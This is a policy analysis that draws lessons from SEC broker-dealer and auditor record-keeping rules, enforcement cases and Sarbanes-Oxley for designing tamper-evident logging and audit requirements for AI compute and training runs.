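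These numbers are uncertain. The WORM estimate comes from the trade associations that wanted the requirement removed, and the SEC's only support for the tenfold difference is industry feedback that an audit trail would be "substantially lower" in cost. A firm could also take years to save money, because if it leaves its old records in the WORM archive, it has to maintain the archive until their retention periods end. An audit trail is still plausibly cheaper, since adding a log to a system in daily use should cost less than running a separate system. AI companies that already collect telemetry for maintenance and billing would be in a similar position.

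### What each method proves

A WORM archive proves that a record hasn't changed since the firm wrote it, but not that the record was true to begin with or that the firm recorded everything it should have. If a broker takes an order by phone and never creates a ticket, the archive will be missing that order even though no record in it was altered. An examiner can find the omission only by comparing the archive with something the broker doesn't control, such as the records of the firm on the other side of the trade.

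An audit trail has the same two limits, and it also depends on the integrity of the log. Suppose the manager in the example persuades a database administrator to change the ticket directly and remove the log entry. The system will then show 10:44 as the original time, and it will pass the examiner's test because it can still recreate the changes that remain in the log. The SEC says it designed the alternative to protect records as well as WORM does. The protection is equal only while nobody can tamper with the log, and the four required items do not include storing the log in WORM form. A firm could close much of this gap by immediately sending each log entry to a locked archive that its database administrators cannot change.

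### Hash-chained chip logs

A hash chain makes a log tamper-evident. The computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all the entries before it.

As a simplified example, suppose a chip records its utilization every hour and each reading gets a code. To calculate it, we multiply the previous code by 7, add the new reading and keep the last two digits, starting from a code of zero. The last column shows what happens if the operator later changes the second reading from 85% to 5%.

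| Entry | Reading | Calculation | Code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7 × 0 + 90 = 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 85% | 7 × 90 + 85 = 715 | 15 | 35 |
| 3 | 88% | 7 × 15 + 88 = 193 | 93 | 33 |

An inspector who noted the final code, 93, when the chip produced it can recalculate the chain from the altered log and get 33 instead. The same check would expose missing, inserted or reordered entries. With two-digit codes, an operator could soon find a false log that also ended in 93. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two logs with the same code.

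The check works only if the inspector has something the operator cannot replace. An operator who holds the only copy of the log can change the second reading, recalculate the later codes and present a chain that ends in 33 with no visible fault. One remedy is to deposit the latest hash with a regulator or another outside party. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so daily deposits from 100,000 chips would total 3.2 megabytes a day, or about 1.2 gigabytes a year. The regulator would not need to see the log until it had a reason to check. But the operator could still rewrite entries made since the last deposit, much as the manager could alter a ticket before the nightly copy to the archive.

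Digital signatures narrow that window. The chip signs each entry with a secret key stored in its hardware, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An operator can't forge a new entry without the secret key, but one who extracted it could forge the whole history. Signatures also don't stop the operator from deleting the latest entries. If the operator deleted the last of three entries, the first two would still have valid signatures and form a valid chain. An inspector would notice only if they knew the latest hash or how many entries to expect.

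Neither technique can establish that the readings were true. If the firmware reports 5% while the chip runs at 85%, the chip will sign and chain the false figure. Even a perfect log from one chip contains no information about another chip that the operator never declared. An inspector needs outside evidence for both problems, such as the facility's electricity use or a directory of chip owners.

A hash chain also cannot restore altered records. In the example, the inspector can tell that the log is false but cannot recover the second reading of 85% from the codes. The SEC raised this objection to fingerprints in 2003, and it means that a hash-chained log in ordinary rewriteable storage would not meet the WORM standard. A compute rule could use hash chains to protect a WORM archive or an audit trail, but it would still have to require a preserved copy of the log. It would also need a penalty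 for any log that fails the check, since an operator with something serious to hide might prefer a visibly damaged log to a readable one.

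## What has happened to firms that failed to keep records?

Broker-dealers have broken Rule 17a-4 mainly by deleting records too early, storing them where somebody could alter them, or failing to capture them at all. Nearly all the penalty money comes from failures to capture business messages that staff sent from their personal phones.

### Deleted records

In December 2002, the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange and NASD (FINRA's predecessor) fined five broker-dealers $1.65 million each for failing to keep their emails (SEC 2002). The firms were Deutsche Bank Securities, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Salomon Smith Barney and U.S. Bancorp Piper Jaffray. They settled without admitting or denying the findings.

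None of the five firms had an adequate system for keeping email. Some copied it to back-up tapes in case of a disaster, then reused the tapes, often within a year. Some relied on employees to save emails on their own computers, and sometimes erased the hard drives of employees who left. The emails that survived were often scattered across tapes and drives in no useful order, although the rule requires firms to keep records easily accessible for the first two years. An AI company that collects telemetry for maintenance could end up in the same position, because it has no reason of its own to keep the data once its engineers have finished with them.

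According to Out-Law, the regulators noticed the gaps in the firms' emails while investigating whether the firms' investment banking business had influenced their stock analysts' recommendations. The regulators asked for documents about how the firms rated companies and paid their analysts, and the firms failed to produce them.

J.P. Morgan Securities, the broker-dealer arm of JPMorgan Chase, permanently deleted about 47 million messages from some 8,700 mailboxes, according to NYU Law's summary of the SEC's order of June 2023. The messages dated from January to April 2018, so the firm should have kept the business records among them until early 2021. It deleted them by mistake during a project, begun in 2016, to remove messages it no longer had to keep, as InvestmentNews' *SEC fines JPMorgan $4 million for deleting electronic communications* (2023) explains. The firm's archiving vendor had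 assured it in writing that messages still within their 36-month retention period carried a code that would preserve them. But the vendor had not applied the code to part of the archive, JD Supra reports.

Financial Planning's *JPMorgan mistakenly deleted 47 million records, SEC alleges* reports that JPMorgan could not produce messages requested in eight SEC investigations and four by other regulators. The SEC fined the firm $4 million, or about nine cents per deleted message, and the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

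A wrongly set retention lock would have failed in the same way. An AI company would run the same risk whenever it deleted old telemetry to save space. It could reduce the risk by first trying to delete a small sample of copied records that the lock should protect, which is a much better check than a written assurance from the storage provider.

### Records in an alterable format

In December 2016 FINRA fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million, mainly for keeping electronic records in storage that was not WORM (write once, read many). The failures affected millions of records at each firm, and hundreds of millions at some, in most cases for long periods. Three of the firms had also failed to keep some required records at all.

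FINRA justified the fines by citing the risk of tampering and increasingly aggressive attempts to hack into financial data, but it did not identify any record that a hacker or an employee had altered. Records could still have been altered, since a change in ordinary rewriteable storage may leave no trace. In effect, FINRA fined the firms for being unable to rule out tampering. Some of their systems might be lawful today under the audit-trail alternative.

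### Messages on personal phones

The campaign against off-channel communications began on 17 December 2021, when J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $125 million. Its staff had discussed securities business by text, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm had kept none of these messages. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021), the firm admitted that the practice was firm-wide from at least January 2018 to November 2020 and that nobody hid it. Managing directors and other senior supervisors, who were responsible for enforcing the firm's policies, did the same.

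The SEC opened investigations of other firms and gave them an address for reporting their own violations. In September 2022, the SEC (2022) announced that 15 broker-dealers and an affiliated investment adviser had admitted similar failures. Eight banking groups paid $125 million each: Barclays, Bank of America, Citigroup, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and UBS. Jefferies and Nomura paid $50 million each, and Cantor Fitzgerald paid $10 million. The firms also agreed to hire consultants to review how they kept messages from personal devices and how they dealt with employees who broke the rules.

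Later rounds involved more investment advisers and generally smaller penalties. Finance Magnates reports that 11 broker-dealers paid $289 million in 2023 and that 16 firms paid $81 million in February 2024. Another Finance Magnates article reports that ten firms paid $79 million in a separate 2023 round. A-Team Insight covers the August 2024 round, which involved the most firms. The SEC's *Eleven Firms to Pay More Than $88 Million Combined* (2024) announced the September round, and its *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025) announced the last round of the campaign.

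| Round | Firms | SEC penalties |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1 | $125 million |
| September 2022 | 16 | $1,110 million |
| 2023, two rounds | 21 | $368 million |
| February 2024 | 16 | $81 million |
| August 2024 | 26 | $393 million |
| September 2024 | 12 | $88 million |
| January 2025 | 12 | $63 million |
| Total | 104 | $2,228 million |

SIFMA's count of nearly 100 settlements and over $2.2 billion in penalties is therefore about right. The SEC's annual results, reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), list 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, which began in October 2021. The table has more than 95 firms, probably because one action can cover several affiliates. In September 2022, for example, 16 firms paid 11 penalties.

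The table's total is slightly lower probably because it leaves out cases outside the main rounds. FindKnowDo's *SEC FY25 Enforcement Results Reflect Shift in Priorities* puts penalties for early fiscal 2025 at $71 million, about $8 million more than the January round.

These totals exclude parallel fines from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces its own record-keeping rules. The CFTC (2021) fined JPMorgan $75 million. In September 2022 it imposed fines of more than $710 million, according to Reed Smith's *SEC and CFTC Charge Several Firms with Recordkeeping Failures*. Adding just these fines brings the two agencies' combined penalties to about $3.1 billion.

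### What the missing messages did to other investigations

JPMorgan's admissions in 2021 are the clearest evidence that the missing messages mattered. The firm had often answered subpoenas and document requests in numerous SEC investigations without searching its employees' phones. It acknowledged that its recordkeeping failures had deprived the SEC's staff of evidence for long periods, and in some instances permanently. Sanjay Wadhwa, then the SEC's deputy director of enforcement, said the failures had hindered several investigations and forced the staff to take extra steps.

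The evidence from the other cases is weaker. In 2022 the SEC wrote only that the 16 firms' conduct had "likely deprived" it of messages in various investigations. Financial Planning reports that in the 2023 deletion case the SEC called the effect on the twelve investigations "unknown – and unknowable". The SEC's announcements do not name any investigation that failed or any suspect who escaped because a message was missing.

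Messages that a firm failed to capture can sometimes be recovered. In the 2022 investigation, the firms collected messages from the phones of a sample of bankers and traders, which let the SEC establish that the practice was widespread. The investigators had to know whose phones to ask for, and employees had to have kept the messages. An ordinary examination of the firms' archives might have found nothing wrong.

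### Were the penalties proportionate?

Supporters of the campaign argue that it made firms take record-keeping seriously. Radical Compliance's *SEC Chair Talks Messaging Enforcement, Misses Point* (2025) describes the issue as one of accountability, and notes that the JPMorgan settlements required the bank to overhaul how it disciplined employees as well as how it kept records. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC during the campaign, defended it by saying that firms need books and records to control their own risks, according to ThinkAdvisor's *6 Must-Know Tips for Compliant Texting* (2025).

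There is some evidence that firms did change. Experts interviewed for *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* (Jarvis, 2025) said that the campaign had strengthened firms' compliance efforts, and that firms still felt pressure to comply after the large penalties stopped. But these opinions about effort don't show how many conversations moved from personal phones back to systems that the firms archive.

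The earlier history suggests that small fines did not work for long. In 2002, Deutsche Bank Securities, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among the firms that each paid $1.65 million and promised to set up systems for keeping email. By 2022 their staff were using text messages, and all three were among the firms that paid $125 million each, about 76 times as much. A compute rule that named particular logging systems could fail in the same way once companies adopted new ones.

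The SEC also gave firms a strong financial reason to report themselves. In January 2025, one firm that self-reported paid $600,000, while the other 11 paid between $4 million and $12 million each (Simpson Thacher, 2025). Three firms had also received reduced penalties for self-reporting in August 2024. A similar discount might help an AI regulator, because a company will usually discover a gap in its logs before an inspector does.

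Critics mainly object that the SEC never showed that investors were harmed. The agency's present leadership agrees. In the results that CLS Blue Sky Blog reprinted in April 2026, the SEC wrote that the cases had "identified no direct investor harm" and had done nothing to protect investors. It called them a misallocation of resources, driven partly by a "bias for volume of cases".

Nobody can read the lost messages, so regulators can more reasonably ask whether the firm obstructed an investigation. JPMorgan admitted that it had. The SEC had much weaker evidence of obstruction against most of the other firms, but it fined eight banking groups the same amount as JPMorgan. Because these banks differed in size, the SEC probably did not base the fines on the number of messages lost or the investigations affected.

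J.P. Morgan Securities paid $4 million in one case for deleting 47 million messages, which left gaps in twelve investigations, and $125 million in another for failing to capture messages sent outside approved channels. Blame seems to explain the difference better than the amount of evidence lost, since a vendor's mistake caused the deletion, whereas senior managers took part in the unapproved messaging.

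In September 2024, the SEC settled record-keeping charges against Qatalyst, an investment bank, without imposing a penalty because the firm had reported itself and made substantial efforts to comply. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented. Choe and Patrone (2026) recount in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* that the two saw no "achievable path to compliance" and noted that Qatalyst had worked on the problem for at least sixteen years.

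The dissent's argument is strong because no employer can see every message on every employee's phone. Under a rule that treats each missing text as a violation, a careful firm is as guilty as a careless one, and the regulator can distinguish them only when it sets penalties. The argument is much weaker for a firm whose supervisors openly ignored its policy. Drafters of a compute rule could separate careful firms from careless ones by setting a tolerance. For example, they could treat a small share of missing readings as a fault to repair and a larger or deliberate gap as a violation.

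### The change of policy in 2025 and 2026

The SEC brought no similar case between January 2025 and March 2026, when Choe and Patrone wrote. Paul Atkins, who became chairman in 2025, told FINRA's annual conference in May 2026 that the campaign was "exactly how regulators should not act", according to The Bond Buyer's *SEC's Atkins Criticizes Off-Channel Comms Enforcement* (2026). Uyeda had said in March that the agency would no longer prioritize standalone off-channel cases and would pursue people who were causing harm or were highly likely to cause it (Nicodemus, 2026).

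The SEC's penalties have also fallen sharply overall. Its civil penalties for all violations in fiscal 2026 came to $343 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Announces Enforcement Annual Results for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). That is less than a third of what it imposed in the September 2022 off-channel round alone.

However, the SEC has not given up the legal theory behind the cases. In *SEC v. Arete Wealth Management*, it alleges that brokers recommended an oil and gas investment that turned out to be a fraud, and used text messages to hide that they were soliciting investors. The SEC kept its record-keeping charge against the firm when it amended the complaint in April 2025.

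Arete argued that the rule's phrase "business as such" was too vague to enforce, and cited the commissioners' own criticism of the campaign. The complaint about vagueness dates back at least to the 2002 fines, after which a critic quoted by Bank Systems & Technology called the phrase a 1939 standard that firms now had to apply to millions of messages. In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss the charge. The judge found that the texts dealt with basic broker-dealer business, such as soliciting customers and raising funds, and observed that "the rules say what they say." The ruling confirms that the rule can cover texts, but leaves harder cases open, such as a message that mixes business with gossip.

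The judge also let the SEC pursue the brokers personally for helping the firm break the rule. They knew that Arete banned texting, and the judge inferred that they also knew the firm would not keep the messages. But the judge rejected one of the SEC's fraud theories, that two of the brokers had committed fraud by hiding their conduct in texts.

Firms that settled earlier have had little relief. Besides paying a penalty, many had to give undertakings, which are promises to take specific steps such as hiring a consultant. Ten of the 12 firms in the September 2024 round agreed to hire one, according to Seward & Kissel (2024). Global Relay's *Off-Channel Communications* reports that Apex Clearing, a broker-dealer that settled, complained of "substantially less burdensome undertakings" for other firms facing similar charges. The SEC refused to reopen the settlements, citing its interest in keeping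 them final. Apex appealed, and in March 2026 the case was still before the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

The SEC has also lost messages of its own. Global Relay reports that the SEC agreed to pay the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase $150,000 after a public records request revealed that texts at the agency had been deleted.

FINRA still brings some cases, including a $750,000 fine in January 2026 against the broker-dealer Benjamin F. Edwards & Co. over off-channel messages. *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* (Sullivan, 2026) contrasts the two regulators' priorities. But off-channel messages no longer seem to be among FINRA's top priorities. *Securities Enforcement Roundup June 2026* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) lists FINRA's continuing priorities as the duty to act in retail customers' best interest, trade reporting and money laundering.

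A firm that stopped monitoring its employees' texts today might avoid a fine under the current Commission, but it would have a gap in its records if a later Commission took a different view.

### The limits of a rule about storage

The penalties described here, excluding the CFTC's, total about $2.33 billion. Firms paid about 99% of that for messages they never captured, 0.6% for keeping records in an alterable format and 0.5% for deleting records. Storing every email in a flawless WORM archive would not have prevented the violations by the 16 firms fined in 2022.

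These shares reflect regulators' choices, and one SEC chairman's campaign accounts for most of the money, so they don't measure how often each type of failure happens. Alteration may be rare in the enforcement record because WORM storage prevents it, or because investigators seldom detect it. The figures are a good reason not to build a compute rule mainly around the format requirement, but they don't justify dropping it.

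Chip telemetry should be easier to capture than employees' conversations, because software can record it without relying on anyone to choose the right app. The likely failures are that an engineer switches off logging to fix a fault and forgets to turn it back on, or that a new group of machines goes into service before anyone connects it to the archive. A company with something to hide could do either on purpose.

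Inspectors could detect missing chip readings more easily than missing texts, since they can calculate how many readings to expect. If 100,000 chips each report once an hour, the archive should gain 2.4 million readings a day. If somebody disabled logging on the 314 chips in Shavit's example, 7,536 readings would be missing each day. A rule could require the operator to count the readings daily and explain any shortfall while the engineers still remember what happened. The count would not cover undeclared chips.

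## Why must auditors keep their workpapers for seven years?

In October 2001, as the SEC began asking about Enron's accounts, staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded documents and deleted emails about the company. They could point to the firm's retention policy, which told them to discard material that did not belong in the final audit file. A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction in June 2002. In 2005, after the firm had stopped auditing public companies, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had not properly required the jury to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

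Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 802 made it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, and required the SEC to write a retention rule for auditors. Section 103 required the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write a standard for what an audit file must contain. The PCAOB sets standards for auditors of US public companies and inspects their work. Its standard requires auditors to document their work, and the SEC's rule requires them to keep whatever documents they create, much as Rule 17a-3 requires broker-dealers to make records and Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep those records.

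### From five years to seven

Section 802 of the Act requires auditors to keep workpapers for five years from the end of the fiscal period in which the audit ended, but section 103 requires at least seven years. In *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* (2002), the SEC proposed five years for the new rule and asked whether seven would be better.

Senator Patrick Leahy gave the Senate a clear rationale for the five-year figure. He said that auditors should keep records for as long as effective enforcement required, and that most of the relevant laws had a five-year limitation period. That is a better reason than any the SEC has given for the three- and six-year periods in Rule 17a-4.

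The SEC nevertheless adopted seven years in January 2003, mainly for administrative reasons. According to its final release, *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* (2003), a single period would avoid confusion between the two sets of rules. Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, expected most firms to keep everything for seven years anyway. Another commenter thought that maintaining two retention periods would cost more than keeping everything for the longer one. PricewaterhouseCoopers and the accountants' professional body objected that the extra years would raise costs without a matching benefit. In reply, the SEC did not argue that investigators needed the extra time.

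Drafters of compute rules should therefore be careful about citing seven years as a period that experience has proved necessary. The better lesson is that two regulators who want overlapping records should agree on one retention period.

On 9 September 2026 the PCAOB voted to cut the retention period for records of a firm's quality-control system from seven years to five, in a package meant partly to reduce compliance costs (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved the change on 2 November (Bramwell, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, 2026), and it takes effect on 15 December. The change does not affect the workpapers of individual audits, for which section 103 sets a seven-year minimum that only Congress can lower.

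### How the starting event changes the date

The SEC changed both the number of years and the event that starts the retention period. Suppose a company's fiscal year ends on 31 December 2026. Its auditor finishes the audit on 26 February 2027 and gives the company permission to use the audit report on 1 March.

| Requirement | Starting event | Earliest destruction |
|---|---|---|
| SEC proposal: five years | End of the fiscal year in which the audit ended, 31 December 2027 | 1 January 2033 |
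| SEC final rule: seven years | End of the audit, 26 February 2027 | 26 February 2034 |
| PCAOB standard: seven years | Release of the report, 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2034 |

Going from five years to seven adds only about 14 months here, because the proposed period would have started ten months after the audit ended. If the audit had ended on 15 December 2027, the auditor could still have destroyed the file on 1 January 2033 under the proposal, but would have to keep it until 15 December 2034 under the final rule. The final rule therefore adds the most time for audits that finish late, some of which are late because the auditor and the company disagreed about the accounts.

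The retention period also ends on the same date for every document in the file. If each document had its own starting date, as a broker-dealer's order tickets do, the auditor could destroy a planning memo from June 2026 in June 2033, about eight months before the rest.

The PCAOB chose to start the seven years when the auditor releases its report, because the auditor controls that date, whereas the company controls when it files its accounts. If the auditor issues no report, the seven years run from the date the fieldwork was substantially complete, or from the date work stopped if the auditor could not finish. A compute rule that counted from a model's release would need a similar fallback, because otherwise the period for an abandoned training run would never start.

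### What Rule 2-06 covers

The SEC's requirement is in Rule 2-06 of Regulation S-X, its rulebook for financial statements. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Retention of audit and review records*, covers workpapers and other documents that form the basis of an audit. It also covers emails, memos and other records that were created, sent or received in connection with the audit and that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data related to it. The rule applies to audits of public companies and registered investment companies, and foreign auditors of US-listed companies must follow it too.

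An auditor must keep these records even if they contain significant information that is inconsistent with the final conclusions. For example, if an expert at the accounting firm's national office writes a memo criticising the client's accounting, the audit team must keep the memo even if the partner in charge overrules the expert.

The SEC's first draft went further and covered anything that might "cast doubt" on the auditor's conclusions, a phrase close to one Leahy had used about Andersen. Accounting firms objected that almost any remark could cast doubt on something. One argued that the draft could cover every temporary error, including mistakes in addition. Another commenter feared that the draft would deter auditors from asking legitimate questions. The association of state accountancy boards supported the draft because the boards' lawyers often complained that they received only the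 documents that backed the final report.

The SEC settled on inconsistent information about a "significant matter", with significance judged objectively from the facts. Auditors may generally discard:

- superseded drafts of memos, financial statements or regulatory filings;
- notes on those drafts that reflect incomplete or preliminary thinking;
- earlier copies of workpapers that somebody corrected for typing errors or a trainee's mistakes;
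- duplicates;
- voicemail messages.

Auditors must keep a document on the list of records they may otherwise discard if it contains inconsistent information about a significant matter. This exception is sensible, but the auditor makes the first judgment about what is significant, and a careless auditor has a reason to judge narrowly. Even so, AI companies would benefit from a similar list of records they may delete.

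The rule also doesn't require auditors to copy every client record they look at. The SEC considered making companies keep the records their auditors examined but did not copy. It dropped the idea after companies replied that they couldn't tell which documents an auditor had relied on. An auditor's file can therefore refer to records that the company no longer has.

### The estimated cost

The SEC expected the rule to cost very little. About 850 accounting firms audited some 20,000 public companies and investment companies. The SEC estimated that the rule would add no more than one hour of work for each public-company client, or about 15,000 hours. At $110 an hour, this came to $1.65 million, or less than $2,000 per firm. The SEC also assumed that storage would add almost nothing, because firms already decided what to keep after each audit and would only have to wait longer before discarding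 records.

The firms gave much higher figures. A large firm put its existing retention costs at about $4.5 million and said this would double if it had to keep all the data it received from clients. Another expected to spend $1 million initially and between $500,000 and $1 million a year after that. That annual cost alone would be 30–60% of the SEC's total for the whole profession.

The SEC replied that it had since narrowed the rule. That is a good answer to the first firm, which no longer had to copy its clients' databases, but only a partial answer to the second. The SEC kept its original estimate without recalculating it.

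The second firm also warned that lawsuits would raise the cost of audits by at least 5%, and perhaps by 15–20%, because it would have to hand over more documents and pay more in damages. The SEC called this speculative and pointed out that one purpose of section 802 was to make investigations easier. If a firm pays more in damages because its own files prove it was careless, the money goes to the people it harmed, unlike money spent on storage. AI developers would probably raise the same objection to compute records, and a regulator should count legal fees as a cost of the rule, but not damages.

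### The experienced-auditor test

A complete file is of little use if only its author can understand it. The PCAOB's audit documentation standard, *AS 1215*, requires enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand which procedures the team carried out, when, how extensively and with what results. The file must also show who did and reviewed each piece of work, and when.

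The 2004 appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 1215* explains that the board adapted the test from US government auditing. Government auditors had long reviewed audits they had taken no part in, and PCAOB inspectors would now do the same for audits of public companies. Some commenters wanted the imaginary reader to have as much experience as the partner in charge of the audit. The PCAOB decided that the reader needed only to have a reasonable understanding of auditing and to have done some study of the company's industry and its accounting issues. Auditors therefore have to explain a little more in their workpapers, because the reader may be less expert.

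The file doesn't have to contain a copy of everything the auditor tested. An auditor who checks every 40th invoice starting with number 452 need only record the journal the invoices came from, the first number and the interval. A later inspector can then pull the same invoices, provided the company still has them. But the file must include copies or extracts of significant contracts.

The PCAOB also initially proposed a presumption, borrowed from California law, that undocumented work was not done unless the auditor could prove otherwise. Commenters worried that courts would adopt the presumption in lawsuits, so the PCAOB removed that wording but kept much of the idea in practice. If a procedure appears to be missing, the auditor must produce persuasive evidence that somebody performed it, and an oral explanation alone does not count.

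In 2002, the SEC asked whether auditors would evade the rule by talking instead of writing. The need to show inspectors a record of their work partly addresses this, because an auditor who performs a procedure but describes it only in conversation has nothing to show. Auditors can still discuss a doubt privately and leave no record of it.

The standard separately requires auditors to keep contrary evidence, including records of disagreements within the team. However, they may leave out information that at first seemed contradictory but turned out to be wrong or incomplete. An investigator would have to trust the auditor's judgment that the contradiction was resolved.

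### Closing the file

The auditor must finish all necessary work before releasing the report. The team then has a short period to assemble the final file, after which nobody may remove anything from it. The team may still add documents, but each addition must show when and why it was added and who prepared it. The PCAOB warns that late additions are usually weaker evidence, because memories fade and staff leave.

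Auditors originally had 45 days to assemble the file. The PCAOB voted in May 2024 to cut this to 14 days, and the Federal Register (2024) published the change that June. Bramwell gives two reasons for it in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*: electronic workpapers take less time to assemble than paper ones, and a shorter period leaves less opportunity to alter a file improperly. In the earlier example, the auditor who released a report on 1 March 2027 must close the file by 15 March, instead of 15 April under the old limit.

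The 14-day limit now applies to all firms. Firms that issued audit reports for more than 100 companies in 2024 had to comply for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, which includes their audits of calendar-year 2025. For all other firms, the limit applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so most will first have to meet it in 2027, for their audits of 2026. The amendments to the PCAOB's *AS 1215* that take effect on 15 December 2026 change other paragraphs but not the limit.

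The ban on deletion is stricter than the audit-trail alternative for broker-dealers, which allows logged changes. An auditor who finds a mistake in a closed file must leave it there and add a correction. But the PCAOB's standard doesn't require WORM storage or anything like it. It relies on auditors to comply and on penalties for those who don't.

### Criminal penalties

Section 802 added two crimes to Title 18 of the US Code, the main federal criminal statute. The broader one, 18 U.S.C. 1519, punishes anyone who knowingly alters, destroys, hides or falsifies a record, document or "tangible object" in order to obstruct a federal investigation or the proper administration of a federal agency's business. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The law also covers acts in contemplation of an investigation, so staff who shred records before one begins can still be guilty.

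The narrower crime, 18 U.S.C. 1520, applies to auditors and carries up to 10 years in prison for knowingly and willfully violating either the statute's five-year retention requirement or the SEC's retention rule, Rule 2-06. An auditor who deliberately destroys a workpaper in the sixth year can therefore commit a crime by violating the SEC rule, even though the statute's own five-year period has ended. Prosecutors don't have to show that the auditor meant to obstruct an investigation, but an honest mistake is not enough to convict.

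The Supreme Court limited section 1519 in *Yates v. United States* (2015). John Yates, a commercial fisherman in Florida, had caught undersized grouper, and a federal officer told him to bring the fish back to port. Prosecutors alleged he had his crew throw them overboard and replace them with larger ones. He was convicted under section 1519 on the theory that a fish is a tangible object. The Court reversed the conviction five to four. Four justices in the majority read "tangible object" as one used to record or preserve information, and the fifth agreed with the result on narrower grounds. The dissenters thought the words plainly covered a fish.

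Under the decision, the law still covers the items that matter most for compute records. A telemetry log is a record, and a storage drive is an object that preserves information. An AI chip is a harder case because it mainly processes data, although a chip that stored weight snapshots, as Shavit proposed, would be closer to a drive. If an operator destroyed an ordinary chip to hide how many chips it owned, prosecutors might need a different law.

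Section 1519 isn't limited to finance, so it could already apply to an AI company that destroyed logs to obstruct a federal agency. But it doesn't require companies to keep logs, and it applies only if prosecutors can prove intent to obstruct. Section 1520 requires auditors to keep their records and punishes deliberate violations without that proof. A compute rule would need a similar provision if lawmakers wanted to punish companies for deliberately discarding records even when prosecutors can't prove why.

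### Altered workpapers

One early criminal case concerned NextCard, an internet credit-card company whose bank regulators closed in February 2002. Thomas Trauger, a partner at Ernst & Young, had overseen the audit of its 2000 accounts. After regulators began to question the bank's condition, he and colleagues altered the workpapers to make the audit look more thorough than it had been. They made the changes months after the audit ended, by which time the later PCAOB standard would have required the file to be closed. Trauger pleaded guilty in 2004 and was sentenced to one year in prison in 2005.

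The PCAOB has since punished several firms for similar conduct. In December 2016 it fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million. Staff there had altered workpapers before an inspection, and some then gave false testimony to investigators. The PCAOB also sanctioned 12 of the firm's former partners and staff. In December 2022 it fined KPMG's Colombian firm for giving inspectors altered documents.

Workpaper dates can also be falsified. In September 2021 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Canadian firm $350,000 because staff had changed their computer clocks to backdate their approval of workpapers. Requiring a date on every entry gives little protection if the date comes from the author's own computer.

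In these cases, the people who altered the records were often protecting themselves rather than the audited company. Regulators can't tell how common alteration is from the cases they discover, because successful alterations go undetected. But the cases show that prison sentences and fines have not stopped it, which is a reason to add technical protection to an auditor's file.

### An auditor's file on a training run

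Under the broker-dealer model, the regulated company keeps evidence of its own conduct. Sarbanes-Oxley adds a second set of records, which the auditor keeps as evidence of the audit. If the company later destroys or changes its records, the auditor's file may show their original contents. An inspector can also use the file to judge the auditor, who might otherwise sign a report after doing almost no work.

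An outside auditor could keep a similar file on an AI training run. Suppose a developer declares the 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP run from the first section and says that it saved 500 checkpoints. The auditor's file would hold:

- the claims the auditor checked, such as the total computation and the data used, with the chips and dates they cover;
- hashes of the checkpoints, telemetry and billing records, with the time the auditor received each hash;
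- the method for choosing which parts of the run to repeat;
- for each repeated part, the starting and ending checkpoints, the data batches, the number of steps, the hardware and software, the accepted tolerance and the measured distance between the two sets of weights;
- the comparison of declared operations with metered chip-hours, and the developer's explanation of any difference;
- failed tests, contrary evidence and disagreements within the audit team;
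- the name of the person who did each piece of work, the name of the reviewer, and both dates;
- a summary of the significant findings, the signed report, and any later additions with their dates and reasons.

This file's intended reader might be an engineer who has trained large models and studied the developer's type of hardware but had no part in the audit. The file alone should let that engineer repeat the tests and understand why the auditor accepted the results.

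The method for invoices would work for checkpoints. The auditor could pick a random number from 1 to 40, say 12, and test every 40th checkpoint from there (12, 52, 92 and so on up to 492). The auditor would then repeat 13 parts of the run, each from one checkpoint to the next. Any false stretch of 40 or more consecutive parts would include at least one that the auditor repeats, but a single false part would have only a 1 in 40 chance of being selected. The developer should have to deposit hashes of all 500 checkpoints before the auditor picks the number. Otherwise it could prepare honest versions of just the parts it knew the auditor would test.

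If the checkpoints are evenly spaced, repeating 13 of the 499 parts would take about 2.6% of the full run's 21.6 million chip-hours, or roughly 560,000. An auditor might well choose a smaller sample to save money. The auditor should then note this in the file, because a later inspector needs to know how much of the run nobody checked.

The requirement to keep contrary evidence would matter most when auditors compare chip-hours. In the first section's example, the meters counted 8.4 million more chip-hours than the declared run required. Suppose the developer says failed jobs account for the difference. One member of the audit team thinks the failures are too small to explain it, but the partner accepts the explanation. Under the PCAOB's standard, the team member's objection and the partner's reasons would both stay in the file. If an investigator later found an undeclared training run, those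 notes would show what the auditor knew.

The file needs to contain only the checkpoints' hashes, not the checkpoints. But if the developer deletes a checkpoint, an inspector can see which part the auditor tested but cannot test it again. A compute rule could require the developer to keep the 26 checkpoints at the start and end of the tested parts for as long as the auditor keeps the file. Public companies avoided a similar duty because they couldn't tell which documents their auditors had relied on. That objection would not apply here, because the auditor could give the developer a list of the checkpoints to keep.

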